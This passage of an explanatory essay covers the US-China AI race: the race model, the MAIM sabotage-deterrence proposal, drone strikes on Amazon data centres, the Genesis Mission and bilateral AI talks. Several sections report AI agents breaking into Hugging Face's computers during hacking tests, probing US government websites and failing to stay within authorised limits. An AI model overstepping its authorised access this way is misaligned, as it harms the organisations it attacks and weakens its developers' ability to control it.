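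Some of the model's assumptions fit competing states fairly well. The United States and China distrust each other, no higher authority can make either keep a promise, and Trump has described the contest as having a single winner. If the country with more hardware usually wins, µ is high and a country gains little by cutting corners, so a hardware race could be safer than a race between equally equipped teams.

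Other assumptions in the race model also fit real AI development poorly. Companies decide how carefully to train an AI system, and each country has several competing companies. The race model treats capability as fixed, but a state or company can buy more of it. A real race may also continue after one side gets there first. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and being second did not leave it powerless.

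The model's result about information is also hard to apply to states. Its teams don't know their rivals' capabilities, but they know the range of possibilities and never panic. A government that cannot see a rival's progress may assume the worst, as American officials feared in 2016. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make trust harder to build. Their model shows how careful teams could end up taking large risks, but its percentages are not forecasts for the United States and China.

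### Fear of a decisive lead

A disaster in the race model is an accident, whereas a war needs someone to attack. One possible reason is fear that a rival's AI will soon give it a permanent military advantage. A coldly calculating government would attack if:

reduction in the probability of domination × cost of domination > cost of the conflict

Suppose a state rates the harm of being dominated by a rival at 100 and the harm of a limited conflict at 20. If an attack is certain to stop the rival, it lowers the expected harm when the probability of domination is above 20%. If an attack only halves that probability, the threshold rises to 40%. A conflict between nuclear powers might do more harm than domination, and then attacking would always raise the expected harm.

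Politicians who say that the winner takes everything give the other side a reason to expect more harm from being dominated. But neither Washington nor Beijing behaves as if it fully believes this. Washington has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a country feared imminent domination, it would probably buy every chip it could, and its rival would be foolish to sell it any.

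### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (an AI executive) think the same fear could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

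The argument is that an AI far more capable than people would endanger other states, either because its owner could dominate them or because nobody could control it. Other states would therefore sabotage any project that came close to building one, using spies, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. Governments that expected this would not start such a project, so nobody would have to carry out the threat. The three who make this argument deny that they are advocating attacks. They say that states already have the means and motive for sabotage, and that it is better to build a stable system of deterrence around this.

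*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper that also opposes an AI race, raises a serious objection to MAIM. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, ballistic missiles would be the only threat left, and that would be dangerously unstable. Better computer security keeps thieves from stealing powerful models, but under MAIM it would also remove the mildest ways to stop a project.

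The comparison with nuclear weapons has other weaknesses. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is easy to recognise. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, based on its own judgement that a rival's AI is becoming too capable. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Cyberattacks are also hard to use as a public threat, because a state that reveals a weakness in its rival's computers gives the rival a chance to fix it.

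The closest precedent for sabotaging an AI project is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. It did not start a war, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues, but Iran repaired the damage and went on enriching uranium. Sabotage might likewise delay an AI project by months rather than end it.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, after joint American and Israeli strikes on Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

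Amazon divides its UAE operation into three zones with separate power and cooling, so that the service can survive the loss of one. The drones disabled two of them, and banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing company reported disruptions. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* also attributed a two-day closure of the UAE stock market and some of the chaos at Gulf airports to the outages, though a war in the region could have caused both on its own.

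In September Amazon said it could not restart several of its data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers had permanently lost data. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the attack as a test of the region's plans to become an AI centre.

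It was unclear at first whether Iran had aimed at the data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then said they had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted US military work there. Amazon would not comment. An American defence contractor said sensitive government work stays in US-only facilities, but acknowledged that some contractors' data might have been affected. Even if the Guards were wrong about what was in the building, commercial companies' military contracts gave them a reason to attack it.

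The strikes are evidence that data centres can become targets in a war, but they are weak evidence about MAIM. Nobody has suggested that Iran was trying to stop an advanced AI project, and the war had already begun and was not fought over computing. A large training site might be more vulnerable than a cloud service, because Amazon could advise customers to move to other regions, whereas a company cannot quickly replace hundreds of thousands of linked chips. But the company could save copies of the unfinished model elsewhere and resume training on other machines.

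### Weapons and computer attacks

AI could also make a crisis more dangerous if armed forces let it act too quickly for people to intervene. In September 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to keep people responsible for such systems and to preserve the skills of those who work with them, but Congress has not passed either.

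An accident in July showed how an unintended attack might happen. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent testing organisation, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry instead of another American company, Beijing might have mistaken the attack for a deliberate act by the US government, particularly during a crisis.

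Bessent said in November that any attack using AI came from Chinese models, and that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence. The July attack contradicts the first claim. It also complicates the second, because a more capable American model can also be dangerous if its developers lose control of it.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools in a single programme, the Genesis Mission. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), he wrote that the United States was in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

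The programme's main product is a shared platform where scientists can train models on government data and use AI agents to propose and test hypotheses. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computers and 270 days (until 21 August 2026) to try to show the platform working on one challenge. The department had funded 297 projects by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

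The fields the order lists are civilian, including biotechnology, energy and computer chips. But the programme involves all 17 of the department's national laboratories, three of which work on nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) includes the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile among the aims. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, said the programme would help give the country "an unmatched strategic edge over our adversaries".

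In a request for ideas from industry, NNSA included "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" in its part of the work, which goes beyond the upkeep originally promised under stockpile stewardship. The agency's first demonstration was a national security product called Aires Tide, which NNSA claims was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Some of the savings may come from new production methods rather than AI.

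AI may help the laboratories most with data they already have. According to Scientific American, they plan to use it to search old records of classified experiments and weapons tests, some on film or in handwritten notes. The United States has far more nuclear test data than China, so American laboratories would have more material for the same AI to use. Chinese planners could reasonably worry about this even if both countries had equally fast computers. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group critical of Livermore's weapons work, argues that the public should watch the laboratory's role in Genesis closely because the laboratory can use the same data, experiments and computers both to maintain weapons and to develop new ones.

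The department is also buying machines suited to AI. Los Alamos is getting a second new machine, Vision, alongside Mission, and NNSA (2026) expects the pair to cut some research from months to minutes. In October 2025 the department announced a much larger machine, Solstice, for Argonne, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the B200's 16-bit speed, that would be:

100,000 × 2,250 ÷ 990 ≈ 227,000 H100-equivalents

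This is slightly more than Colossus had in March 2025, but only about a ninth of what the two largest company sites have now.

Genesis's budget makes the comparison with the Manhattan Project look weaker still. The wartime project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Colossus's hardware alone cost 15 times that amount. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models. Darío Gil, who directs the programme, told FedScoop that funding was limiting its impact.

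Genesis therefore helps American weapons laboratories use AI better, but it probably does little to advance the most capable models, which the laboratories mostly get from companies. Its greater effect on the AI race may be political, because foreign governments can read an official text that compares Genesis to the building of the first atomic bomb.

### China's counterparts

China's closest public equivalent is AI Plus, a mainly civilian government plan from August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry and public services. China has not announced a programme that connects its nuclear weapons laboratory to AI.

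The laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, may still have advanced chips. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that it had acquired American chips at least a dozen times since 2020, despite being under US export restrictions since 1997. The purchases show that it wanted modern processors, but not how it used them. Chinese universities and research centres with military links have also been buying AI hardware, mostly in small amounts. China and the United States may be doing similar work, but the United States publicises its work, so Chinese officials probably know more about the American programme than American officials know about China's.

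### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies military AI, thinks "AI arms race" is the wrong term. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that an arms race involves unusually rapid growth in military spending or forces, driven by a rival, and that military AI did not meet this standard. AI then accounted for less than 1% of the US defence budget. He considered AI a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, which armed forces would adopt along with everyone else.

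The sources of the money support his view. Microsoft has said it will invest $15.2 billion in the UAE alone between 2023 and 2029, according to NDTV, about three times what federal agencies have committed to Genesis. Companies build data centres because they expect customers or fear losing them to competitors. Most of this construction would probably continue even if the United States and China became allies.

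A commercial race can still create military danger. The same chips can serve a bank or an army, so a foreign military may feel threatened even when private companies bought them. Scharre himself warned that armed forces afraid of falling behind might deploy unsafe systems before testing them properly. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be harmful even if there was none, because it could discourage caution and cooperation and help start a real one.

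Evidence since 2021 has somewhat weakened Scharre's case but not overturned it. Governments now say they restrict chips because of their rivals' AI, and the US military plans a separate command for autonomous warfare. These measures are closer to an arms race in the strict sense than building data centres is. The AI industry as a whole is still poorly described as an arms race, although the term is reasonable for a few military programmes.

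### The pauses of 2026

The race model predicts that a team will not slow down on its own, but several companies did in 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that after the Hugging Face attack it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of one kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

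OpenAI paused again in September, halting training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. Reuters then relayed a report that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Meanwhile, Anthropic released a new model on 22 September.

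OpenAI was thus willing to lose time while a close competitor moved ahead, which suggests that its managers did not expect a few weeks' delay to be decisive. They may also have feared lawsuits, regulators or another embarrassing attack, risks that the race model leaves out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

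These pauses are better evidence that restraint is possible than that it will last. They followed accidents, and each company could decide when to resume. They applied to training and releases, not to building data centres. If a company keeps adding hardware during a pause, it can make up lost time quickly once it starts again.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China took a smaller step, agreeing to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks were to take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

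Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The incident channel could help in the kind of case that the Hugging Face attack suggests, by letting one government quickly tell the other that an intrusion was an accident. But the other government would have to believe it, and a state that had attacked on purpose could make the same claim.

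Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement appears to extend the same principle to conventional war.

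Bessent's wording leaves the agreement's scope unclear. A system that shoots down incoming missiles makes military decisions, but a government could say that each shot is not a major action. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Checking compliance would be difficult because the same drone can fly with or without a person approving its targets, and a software update can switch it between the two.

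On the day of the meeting, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation and open-source AI, which would also help China reduce other countries' dependence on American companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Bessent saw no contradiction between competing over AI and keeping people in charge of major military operations. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly set up a hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, while continuing to build missiles.
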